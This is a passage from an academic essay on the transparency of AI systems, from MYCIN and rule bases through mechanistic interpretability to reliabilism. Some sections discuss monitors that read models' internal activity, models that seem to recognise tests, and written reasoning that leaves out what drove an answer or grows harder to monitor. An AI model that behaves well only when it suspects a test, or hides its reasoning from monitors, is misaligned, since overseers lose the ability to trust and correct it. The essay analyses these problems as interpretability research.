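A person can read every step of MYCIN's reasoning without knowing what justifies it. Creel's three forms of transparency wouldn't supply that justification, because the algorithm, the code and the record of a consultation don't contain it. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) similarly describes MYCIN as a "shallow" system, with no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them.

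The lack of support also makes it hard to judge how MYCIN combined evidence. Steroids and a low white cell count both point to *E. coli* because they are signs of weakened defences. A reader can't tell from the rules alone whether the second sign should raise the certainty from 0.4 to 0.85 or whether it partly repeats the first.

Some rules, such as "If the patient is male, the patient is not pregnant", need no medical theory to justify them. Causal rules do, and the person who wrote one may be the only one who knows its justification. Sometimes even that person doesn't know it. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively.

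Clancey (1982) reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that other people found MYCIN's rules hard to change. One rule is a table that converts the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into certainty factors for four types of meningitis. An expert summarized the table by saying that a level below 40 suggests a virus and a level above 100 suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. The reason is that infection stimulates protein production. Without that explanation, a physician new to MYCIN would have little basis for changing the table's numbers.

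By 1993, Clancey thought his framework held up but that he had misunderstood support. He had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought it more accurate to describe them as representations of what three particular doctors knew. He had also treated a justification as an objective record of why a rule was correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, which should explain what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it. He added that "glass box design" is a relation between a design and the practices of a community, not a property of the system.

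This fits well with the view that transparency depends on the person, but a history of the design should not replace the medical reasons. A doctor deciding whether to break the tetracycline rule needs to know what the drug does to teeth, regardless of who wrote the rule or what it replaced. Clancey's more practical suggestion was to give students MYCIN and challenge them to find real cases where it failed and explain why.

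### Writing the reasons down

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept strategy separate from medical facts. One of its strategic rules is to pursue unusual causes if there are any. For bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the organisms labeled "unusual causes". It asks whether the patient is a compromised host before asking about white blood cells, an order that now has a medical reason and that an efficient physician would follow.

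The work took many hours of consultation with the original authors and was incomplete. Some strategy remained hidden in the order of the new rules. None of the systems that Clancey compared recorded support. He later noticed that if a programmer replaces "ask general questions first" with the exact conditions for doing so, such as being in a hurry, the program needs more information and may fail to follow the advice when it would have helped.

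William Swartout tried to supply the missing support. His example was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in large amounts. Its explanations were English translations of its own code. If the patient's calcium was high, it would report that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, notes that steps like the second were mostly record-keeping and more likely to confuse a physician than help. The program also couldn't explain why calcium mattered. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to the way a person can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

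His solution, also called XPLAIN, was to have one program write the medical program and keep a record of its reasons. It started from two sources:

- A *domain model* of medical facts. For example, low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to set their own pace, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. High calcium and digitalis have the same effect.
- *Domain principles* about what to do. One was to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that can cause the same dangerous change as the drug.

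XPLAIN matched this principle to the facts and generated one piece of code for potassium and another for calcium. When a physician asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could retrace the match and explain the danger common to both cases.

XPLAIN did record support, but only to a certain depth. In Swartout's sample consultation, the physician learns why low potassium calls for a smaller dose but not how the program calculates the reduction. The domain model also states its causal links without further evidence. Someone has to know these links before they can be recorded, which may be why digitalis was a good choice of subject. Clancey found that most of MYCIN's causal rules concerned complications that were hard to describe as physiological processes, so there may be no full justification to write down for them.

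In Swartout's informal trials with medical students and doctors, one participant didn't know how to answer when the program asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, because it was abnormal but steady. Swartout didn't design XPLAIN to deal with confusion about what its questions meant.

### Thousands of rules

Large rule bases were also hard to maintain. R1, later called XCON, checked customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation, added missing parts and worked out how to arrange the components, typically about 90 of them. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the prototype had about 250 rules in April 1979 and 750 by September. A rewrite in 1980 reduced this to about 500, but by December there were 850. Bobrow and colleagues put the total at about 3,500 in 1986. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987)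 put it at 6,200, with about half of the rules changing every year.

McDermott thought that this kind of program had to grow piece by piece, because experts recognised what knowledge it lacked only when they saw its mistakes. He also found that this growth made the rules convoluted and harder for maintainers to understand. When his team rewrote the program, they eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, finding generalisations and simplifying strategies.

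The rules also affected one another. When several rules matched a situation, R1's programming language generally chose the one that took the most details into account. A new rule for a special case could therefore stop an old rule from applying, even though nobody had edited the old one. To predict what a rule would do, a maintainer had to know which other rules might take precedence. A further problem, which Yen, Juang and MacGregor identify in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, is that the purpose of each rule is usually not well specified.

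R1 was useful despite these problems. McDermott's team added two large capabilities with almost no change to existing rules, and new staff learned to maintain the program after about three months of practice. According to Bobrow and colleagues, R1 eventually configured over 97 per cent of orders for one family of computers and was well worth the high cost of maintenance. Soloway and colleagues also describe its performance as satisfactory, but say that it was becoming harder to change. The company developed a new rule language, RIME, mainly to make maintenance easier.

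### Are rules understandable by nature?

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes three meanings of transparency in machine-learning models. *Simulatability* means that a person can take in the whole model at once and work out its output for a given input. *Decomposability* means that each part of the model makes sense on its own. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method, though some later papers, such as *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), use the term for how a model gets from input to output.

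Size is the main limit on simulatability. R1 typically took about 1,000 steps to configure an order, and at each step its language compared all 850 rules with the current situation, for a total of about 850,000 comparisons. A person could skip most of these because the rules were grouped by task, but would still need hours for one order and would hardly have the whole program in mind at the end.

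Decision trees have a similar problem. They make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answers. A tree that is 20 questions deep can have over a million endpoints. Each prediction is easy to trace because it takes at most 20 answers, but nobody could understand the whole tree.

Lipton argues that rules, trees and linear models are not inherently understandable. According to a summary of Lipton's paper, unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than fairly compact neural networks. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) raises the same doubt about large linear models, which add up weighted features. How small a model must be for a person to understand it depends on the user, but *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) reports Lipton's view that differences between users stop mattering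 after a few orders of magnitude. Some people might manage 20 rules and others 50, but nobody can keep 6,200 in mind.

People can also misread a small model. Suppose a linear model predicts house prices from the number of rooms, with a positive weight on rooms. If the developer adds floor area as a second feature, the weight on rooms may become negative, because more rooms in the same area means smaller rooms. Both weights are easy to read, but neither is simply the value of an extra room, since the first partly reflects floor area and the second holds floor area fixed.

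Lipton's argument is a convincing warning against judging a model by its type, but it doesn't show that the type is irrelevant. A single rule in MYCIN uses terms that a doctor knows, while a single weight deep in a network usually multiplies a value that has no name.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Developers can respond to this problem by keeping models small and readable from the start. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should do so in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, instead of building a black box and trying to explain it afterwards. She thinks explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. One difficulty is that a simplified explanation can differ from the model that makes the decision, whereas people can read a small model directly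 without a separate explanation.

Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be readable. For structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and test results, she says that complex models and much simpler ones often don't differ significantly in accuracy once developers have prepared the data well.

The pneumonia models give her some support. In the 1990s, the readable rules were less accurate, but Caruana and colleagues' later additive model was readable without losing accuracy, so the apparent loss of accuracy from transparency had come partly from the readable methods then available. However, the newer model had dozens of terms, which made it easier to examine piece by piece (decomposability) than to work through in one's head (simulatability).

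Stricter limits on a model's size could reduce accuracy more. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of how interpretable models perform, includes several that meet the stricter standard: ordinary decision trees with limited depth, trees built by a method called GOSDT that looks for the smallest adequate tree, and short formulas found by another method. A tree that asks at most four questions about each person can sort people into at most 16 groups. That may lose no accuracy if risk depends on a few thresholds, but if risk rises smoothly with a dozen measurements, the tree has to treat many different patients as if they were alike.

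Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful features, which are the basis for many decisions about loans, parole and hospital admission. Her examples also include computer vision, where the inputs are pixels and the developer has to find meaningful features first. It is much harder to see how a short list of rules could replace a large language model.

Readable models also have MYCIN's problem with support. Anyone could read the pneumonia rule about asthma, but explaining why it was misleading required knowledge of hospital practice that the rule didn't contain.

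## What is opaque in a deep neural network

A doctor who reads the pneumonia rule about asthma knows what the rule is but may not know why it holds. The developers of a deep neural network usually do not know what rules it follows. They do know its architecture (how many layers and units it has, and how these connect) and its training procedure, and they can print every weight. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) therefore describes the mathematics of such a network as fully transparent.

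The developers of a deep neural network don't know which algorithm its weights carry out, what the numbers inside it stand for, or why a particular input led to a particular output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* uses the term "prediction opacity" for not knowing why a trained network produces its outputs, and distinguishes it from learning opacity, which concerns how training produced the network.

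While Appel and Haken's program was working through the cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, they could in principle have said that it was on case 734 of 1,834 and was checking that case much as they would have themselves. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* imagines a neural network that was trained to do the same job and has so far made no mistakes. Its developers might know which case it was working on, but they couldn't say how it was judging that case.

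### What the network picked up from the data

Florian Boge divides the opacity of deep learning into two dimensions: *how* a network changes in response to data during training, and *what* it learned, meaning the features of the data that its success depends on. Boge argues that these are independent because researchers can reduce one without changing the other.

In one of his examples, physicists trained a network to pick out signs of a hypothetical new particle among ordinary collisions. They then adjusted the data so that the particle's mass carried no information. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer tell the two kinds of collision apart, so it must have depended on mass. The physicists found this out without examining the network's weights or following its training.

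According to Boge, computer simulations don't have this second dimension of opacity. Climate scientists decide what each quantity in their model stands for before they run it. A network's developers usually decide only what its inputs and outputs stand for, and training determines what happens between them.

Boge's distinction is helpful, but "what the network learned" covers both which information the network uses and how it uses it, and we can know the first without knowing the second. The physicists found out which information the network needed, but not what it did with that information. Similarly, pasting the watermark onto a picture of a car showed that the watermark affected the horse classifier's output, but not how the network detected watermarks or combined them with other evidence.

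Humphreys's idea of representational opacity helps explain why the inside of a deep network is hard to interpret. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* recounts that he regarded the representations in these networks as implicit and distributed. They are implicit because people have to transform the numbers before they can tell what the numbers refer to, and often nobody knows the right transformation. They are distributed because many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps to represent many features. By contrast, when a psychiatrist chooses "cortical thickness" as an input to a model, one number stands for one thing.

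Duede concludes from this that scientists have no good general reason to believe that each hidden unit refers to something in the world, as a network's inputs and outputs do (a person's height in centimetres, for example). Duede also warns that interpretation methods which assume every hidden unit does may produce claims nobody can refute. The best reply would be a case in which researchers made specific claims about hidden units and then tested them by altering the network.

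### Addition on a circle

The best-known case of this kind involves adding two numbers *modulo* 113, which means dividing their sum by 113 and keeping only the remainder. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which becomes 17. Clocks work the same way with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network had one layer and about 226,000 weights, and they trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through its examples, it suddenly began to get almost all the other pairs right too.

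Nobody had told the network how to add, and its weights contained nothing like the method children learn at school. Nanda and colleagues found that it placed the numbers on circles and added angles. For a whole number k, which they call a frequency, let

wₖ = 2πk/113

The method then has three steps:

1. Turn each input, a and b, into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa) for a, and likewise for b.
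2. Combine the two points into the point for a + b, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

   sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, calculate cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). Add up the results for several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network never has to divide by 113, because 130 and 17 are the same point on each of these circles. The cosine in the last step reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is exactly when c is the right answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the idea without formulas, explaining that the network represents numbers as rotations and carries out one after the other.

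This network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows how three possible answers to 70 + 60 would score under the slight simplification that all five frequencies count equally.

| Frequency k | Answer 17 (correct) | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
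| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The numbers 17 and 25 are hard to tell apart at frequency 14, because they are eight steps apart and eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to 112/113, almost a full turn. The other frequencies rule out 25.

Wave patterns in the weights could have been a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account by altering the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, its errors increased sharply. When they removed everything except those frequencies, its error measure fell by 70 per cent. Of the 512 units in the main layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing those units with their formulas did not reduce accuracy. The other 79 units fit less well, so the account doesn't fully explain every unit.

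The tests could have refuted these claims about hidden units, so the claims partly answer Duede. But they concern a task that mathematicians already understood perfectly, and nobody understands how to recognise horses that well.

### The same weights and different readers

Everything that Nanda and colleagues described was in the weights when training ended. A person who knows no trigonometry can't follow their explanation, so to that person the weights are still a list of 226,000 numbers. Someone who remembers trigonometry from school can follow the explanation, but would probably never have found it without Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking a pattern down into waves.

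Multiplication shows even more clearly how much a network's opacity depends on the reader. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of network to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in such networks and found every frequency present, with no pattern, which suggested that the networks used a messier method. Nguyen also found, using the usual analysis, that none of the 512 units kept to a single frequency.

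Nguyen then relabelled the numbers from 1 to 112. Each is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, and its new label is the exponent. For example, 3⁵ leaves 17 and 3⁸ leaves 7, so 17 gets the label 5 and 7 gets the label 8. To multiply 17 by 7, one can add the labels to get 13. 3¹³ leaves 6, the same remainder as 17 × 7, which is 119. With the new labels, 496 of the 512 units each used a single frequency, and only four frequencies mattered much. The network had turned multiplication into addition and then apparently added on a circle, as Nanda's network did.

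The relabelling did not change the weights. A reader who knew about these exponents, called discrete logarithms, could find order in weights that looked like noise to an equally careful reader who did not. Nguyen's evidence is somewhat weaker than the evidence for addition because it consists of patterns rather than changes to the network. The method also appeared in only about 80 per cent of networks trained from different random starting weights.

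Even people who know the right mathematics can disagree about what a network is doing. In the original "clock" method for modular addition, a network represents the two numbers as points on a circle and adds their angles. Researchers found that some networks use a variant they named "pizza", which averages the two points, and one network can contain both. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm. That algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

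In the example of 70 + 60, frequency 14 narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are hard to distinguish at that frequency, including 9, 17 and 25. Each of the other frequencies picks out a different group, and 17 fits best overall. In this description, clock and pizza networks do the same thing. They differ only in how they combine the two points. A network's algorithm can therefore have more than one correct description, depending on how much detail the person wants.

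### Tracing one answer through a language model

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network, and they warned that larger models contain bigger and more numerous mechanisms. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A typical unit in a language model does several unrelated jobs, so they faced the problem that Humphreys had described.

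To get around this, the researchers trained a second model to imitate part of the first. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper on the method, calls the second model the replacement model. It has 30 million "features" in place of the original units, and few of them are active at any time. The researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of which features influenced which others, remove the unimportant ones and group the rest by hand.

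In one example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the answer seems to have come partly from a stored association as well as from the intermediate step through Texas.

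The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing activity in the original model. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They could therefore infer a different answer from a different explanation, which is one of the abilities Hills requires for understanding why.

However, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is rough and they chose the prompts themselves, so it doesn't measure how much of the model people understand. Even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Wherever the replacement model fails to match the original, the graph contains error terms that nobody can interpret. The graph also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how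 information moves from one word to another, and doesn't explain them. And an explanation of "Austin" covers only one prompt, so it gives a good idea of what the model would do with Oakland but little idea of how it would answer a medical question.

Later tools are simpler to apply. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses one fixed calculation per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups the model's activity into clusters and mostly ignores those that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example, though they present this as an early result. Such tools show what a model represents at a given point, but not how the model arrived at that representation.

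### From complete explanation to nearer uses

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely by taking the networks apart and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its priorities towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic was already using monitors based on such translation tools, although the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

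Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, describes their turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help AI development go well. Neel Nanda had done most of the work on the addition network.

These decisions suggest that the people with the most experience of the problem don't expect a full explanation of a large model soon. They don't show that such an explanation is impossible. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to whether it is possible, above all that AI systems have already misbehaved and somebody has to find out why.

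Suppose a tool translates part of a model's activity as "this is probably a test". An investigator would learn something important about why the model behaved well, but not how it concluded that it was probably being tested, or whether it would conclude this in a slightly different situation. They would also need to check the translation, for example by suppressing that activity and seeing whether the behaviour changed.

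### Whether human words are enough

Labels like "Texas" describe a network's computation using concepts people already have. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that humans and machines have different concepts, so people need new words to understand AI. Some of these words would name human concepts to teach a model, and others would name a model's concepts for people to learn. The researchers demonstrated the approach with a new word that let users control the length of a language model's answers.

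Some of the evidence from circuit tracing supports them. Lindsey and colleagues call their short labels very rough and say they miss considerable detail. In the Dallas example, they could also replace the Texas features with features for places that aren't American states, but sometimes had to activate those features more strongly to change the answer. The model apparently distinguished between kinds of places in a way that wasn't obvious from the labels.

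The multiplication network, however, suggests that some representations that seem alien may be understandable to someone with the right background. It looked patternless because researchers were using the wrong concept, and the right one was already in number theory textbooks.

McCracken and colleagues had to coin a term, "approximate coset", for groups such as 9, 17 and 25, a small example of what Hewitt and his co-authors recommend. But a mathematician can learn the term from a definition of a few lines that uses only older terms. So the lack of an existing word for a concept doesn't show that people can't grasp it.

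A feature would be difficult to understand if its shortest accurate definition were a list of thousands of exceptions. People could name it and perhaps use the name to control the model, but they wouldn't understand what it picked out, just as most people can repeat the name of a chemotherapy drug without knowing what it indicates about a patient. For the same reason, the word for length is better evidence that new words give people control than that they give understanding. Nobody knows how many features of large models are this hard to define.

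### Reading what the model writes

Many current language models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application can read this reasoning in ordinary language, but it may not fully explain the decision.

The written reasoning is also an output of the network, produced by the same weights as the answer, so reading it does not establish what led to the answer. Suppose a teacher asks a model to grade an essay and mentions that the writer is her daughter. The model writes two sensible paragraphs about structure and evidence and gives the essay an A. If she leaves out the remark and gets similar paragraphs with a B, the remark affected the grade even though the reasoning never mentioned it. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. Studies in 2025 and 2026 found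 that it is often unfaithful because it leaves out things that influenced the answer.

Models can also reason without writing down the steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the step from Dallas to Texas but wrote only "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also examined rhyming couplets written by the model. In about half of these poems, features for possible rhyme words were active before it had written any of the second line. In one case, the feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, but a reader could not tell from the text that the model had chosen the ending first.

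Unwritten reasoning seems to be getting more common as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as one reason to inspect models' internal activity directly.

A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. If a problem takes too many steps for a model to solve internally, the model has to write down some intermediate results and use them, so the text is part of the calculation. Researchers can check this by changing a written result and seeing whether the answer changes. A written admission of cheating is also good evidence, since it would be odd for a model to invent one. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating. Readers can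 reasonably treat the text as testimony, which can be informative but needs checking against other evidence.

### Is any of this opacity essential?

As with the horse classifier, whether the opacity is essential in Humphreys's sense depends on which elements count as relevant. If the relevant elements are the individual calculations, it depends on the network's size. At ten seconds per weight, a person could work through the addition network's 226,000 weights for a single answer in about 80 working days. A model that uses a trillion weights for each word would take far longer than a lifetime, so the opacity of its arithmetic is essential.

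If the relevant elements are the steps of the learned algorithm, the addition network was opaque at first but no longer is, at least to people who know the mathematics, so its opacity was never essential. Duede says it is impossible to evaluate directly how the parts of a hidden layer relate to the world. That may be true of most networks at present, but work on small networks like this one shows that indirect methods can reveal a surprising amount.

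*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* suggests that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing them would fundamentally change how networks learn. This argument concerns training, so even if it is right, people may still come to understand the finished network. For example, Nanda and colleagues worked out the addition method without explaining every weight change that led to it.

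Large models may also do some things that have no short explanation. The addition network spent about its first 1,400 passes memorising its examples. At that stage, the best explanation for a correct answer to one of them would probably have been that the network had seen that pair before. It had no hidden method to discover, just as Thompson's chess table contained no strategy. Someone who knows this understands why the network gives those answers, but can't predict them without something close to the full list of examples. A language model has learned a great many separate facts about the world, so part of it may well be like this.

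For the rest, the main obstacle is the amount of work. A person who labelled one of the replacement model's 30 million features every minute, for eight hours a day, would need about 170 years. A thousand people could do it in about two months, so human limits don't rule it out for a group, though none of them would know all the labels or how the features interact. Researchers could also have another AI system label the features, but that would make the model less opaque to them only if they had good grounds to rely on labels they hadn't checked.

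## Can a system be trusted without being understood?

People often have good grounds to rely on things they haven't checked. Few drivers know how a fuel gauge works, but they believe it because it has usually been right. Computational reliabilism applies the same reasoning to computers. On this view, evidence that a system is reliable can justify believing its output, even if nobody understands how the system produced it.

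Durán and Formanek developed the view to answer the sceptical worry that, if people may believe a result only after examining every step behind it, scientists aren't justified in believing most of what they learn from simulations.

### The argument from reliability

Durán and Formanek start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, which isn't so if a bad machine made today's cup by luck. Applied to computers, the argument runs as follows:

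1. A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it.
2. A computation can be reliable even though nobody can survey its steps.
3. People can find out that a computation is reliable from evidence outside it, such as tests of its results.
4. So people can be justified in believing the results of computations that nobody can survey.

Most people would agree that a computation can be reliable even if no one can follow all its steps. They disagree mostly about how much evidence from outside the computation can establish, and whether people need more than reliability.

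Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, require believers to show that their methods are reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of households. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, so researchers need reasons to rely on that program too. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

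Durán and Formanek's "Grounds for Trust" accepts four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. These include verification and validation (checking that the results match measurements) and robustness, or agreement between different models. In the paper's example, researchers simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with one model that followed individual people and another that moved groups of people between regions. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but 5 to 10 per cent more of the population was infected in the group model, so the agreement supports the predicted timing much more than the predicted size.

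The other two kinds are the past successes and failures of the techniques used, and the knowledge of experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge fairly weak on its own, but they give it more weight in climate science, where validation data are scarce. A trained neural network, however, has few written assumptions for experts to judge, so expert knowledge helps least with networks where testing is hardest.

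### The comparison with instruments

Scientists rely on many instruments that they don't fully understand. Biologists used microscopes for about two hundred years before Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how they form an image. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people can test a microscope by drawing a grid, shrinking it photographically and looking at the result through the microscope. If they see the grid they drew, they have good reason to believe what the microscope shows at that scale.

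Humphreys similarly thought that people should stop insisting on transparency in computational science, because they often can't have it. Durán and Formanek complain that he didn't say what should replace it, though Humphreys later defended a version of reliabilism.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, attributes a microscope's reliability to the optical laws behind its design and calibration, the skill of its user and a scientific community able to judge what the user reports. The comparison with neural networks is weak on the first point, because people who understand the optics of a modern microscope can say which distortions to expect and when, while nobody has a comparable theory of where a particular network will go wrong.

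### Why accuracy is not enough

Durán doesn't think a high test score makes a system reliable. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the chance that the network ranks a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other. Durán treats this as about 95 per cent accuracy, which isn't quite the same. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

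Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for calling anyone a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and their categories had no connection with research on crime. Durán therefore considers not only technical performance but also whether a system draws on established knowledge and expertise, and whether its results survive debate among scientists. For example, a system called BenevolentAI helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Critics objected that the drug would weaken part of the body's defence against viruses and could harm some patients. They could object without examining the algorithm because doctors already knew a good deal about the drug.

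Durán also uses the face classifier to argue against transparency, saying that a look inside it would only reveal how it reached its scores. This seems unfair, because finding that the network was responding to the collars people wore in their photographs would have been an excellent reason to reject it. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explainable AI could make a similar reply.

### Artefacts and new conditions

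Creel has two main objections to relying on opaque systems. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, quotes her view that seeing only the inputs and outputs of a completely opaque system "is not a sufficient basis for explanation". Reliabilists can accept this, since they claim only that people may believe the output. Creel also argues that transparency helps people detect artefacts, features of a result that come from the method rather than the world.

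Scientists can sometimes detect artefacts without transparency. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data have large gaps, which the researchers fill in with several algorithms. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder report that the researchers trust the bright ring in these images because it appears across different methods and settings. They don't trust the positions of bright spots on the ring, which change from one method to another.

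This kind of comparison fails when all the methods share an error. For example, the pneumonia models agreed about asthma only because they had all learned from records shaped by intensive care.

A system's good record may also be weak evidence of how it will perform in new conditions. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network, trained on simulated galaxies, that could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, and researchers couldn't easily tell why, because they didn't know what it had learned. Koskinen describes a small printed patch that researchers designed to make image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. Testing the classifiers on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness.

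Some simple statistics show how much a record can establish. Suppose a system passes n independent tests without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, its chance of passing n tests without a failure falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a failure are good evidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, but they can't show that it fails less than once in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that future cases will be like the tests. Humphreys raised the related problem that errors can be too rare to affect a system's statistics but still be very serious.

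Durán answers that reliability means a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, not just a good record. This definition is better, but people still have to find out what the range is. The user of a mercury thermometer can know from physics that it will stop working at about −39°C, where mercury freezes. Similarly, someone who knew that the horse classifier relied on a watermark could predict which pictures it would get wrong. Understanding how a system works therefore gives some of the best evidence of where it is reliable.

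### Conditions for relying on a black box

Doboszewski and Elder try to say when astronomers can rely on methods they don't understand. They propose four conditions:

- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
- Researchers test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
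- The results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough when astronomers apply the method to a kind of object they have already studied. In a new domain, where nobody has reliable results to test the method against, its results must also agree with independent evidence.

Scientists searching the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for asteroids didn't need to know how their network recognised an asteroid trail, because they could check its results by looking at the images. They trained it on 1,488 trails that volunteers had identified, and it then identified 2,487 more possible trails. The scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701, or about 68 per cent. Without that check, the other 786 would also have gone into the catalogue.

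The PRIMO algorithm only partly meets the conditions. It produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 twice as sharp as the 2019 original, using the same observations. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes which fine details usually accompany which coarse ones. The extra detail therefore comes from the simulations, and astronomers have no independent observations to check it against. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that nobody should rely on PRIMO yet, although it is less opaque than a deep neural network.

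They are more worried about the simulations of the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy. None of these models satisfied all eleven constraints that researchers had drawn from observations. The researchers couldn't tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the calculation was at fault. Tests had shown that something was wrong, but the researchers needed to understand the models better to find out what.

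This is an encouraging case for reliabilism, but as Doboszewski and Elder acknowledge, a biased image of a black hole is unlikely to harm anyone.

### Whom to trust when nobody understands

Koskinen's objection rests on a distinction between trust and reliance. A person who relies on a rope may be disappointed if it breaks, but only someone who can be responsible for their actions can betray trust. Scientists have to trust each other in this sense because they often lack the expertise to check a colleague's work. When they use an instrument they don't understand, they trust its designers, who understand it and can answer for it.

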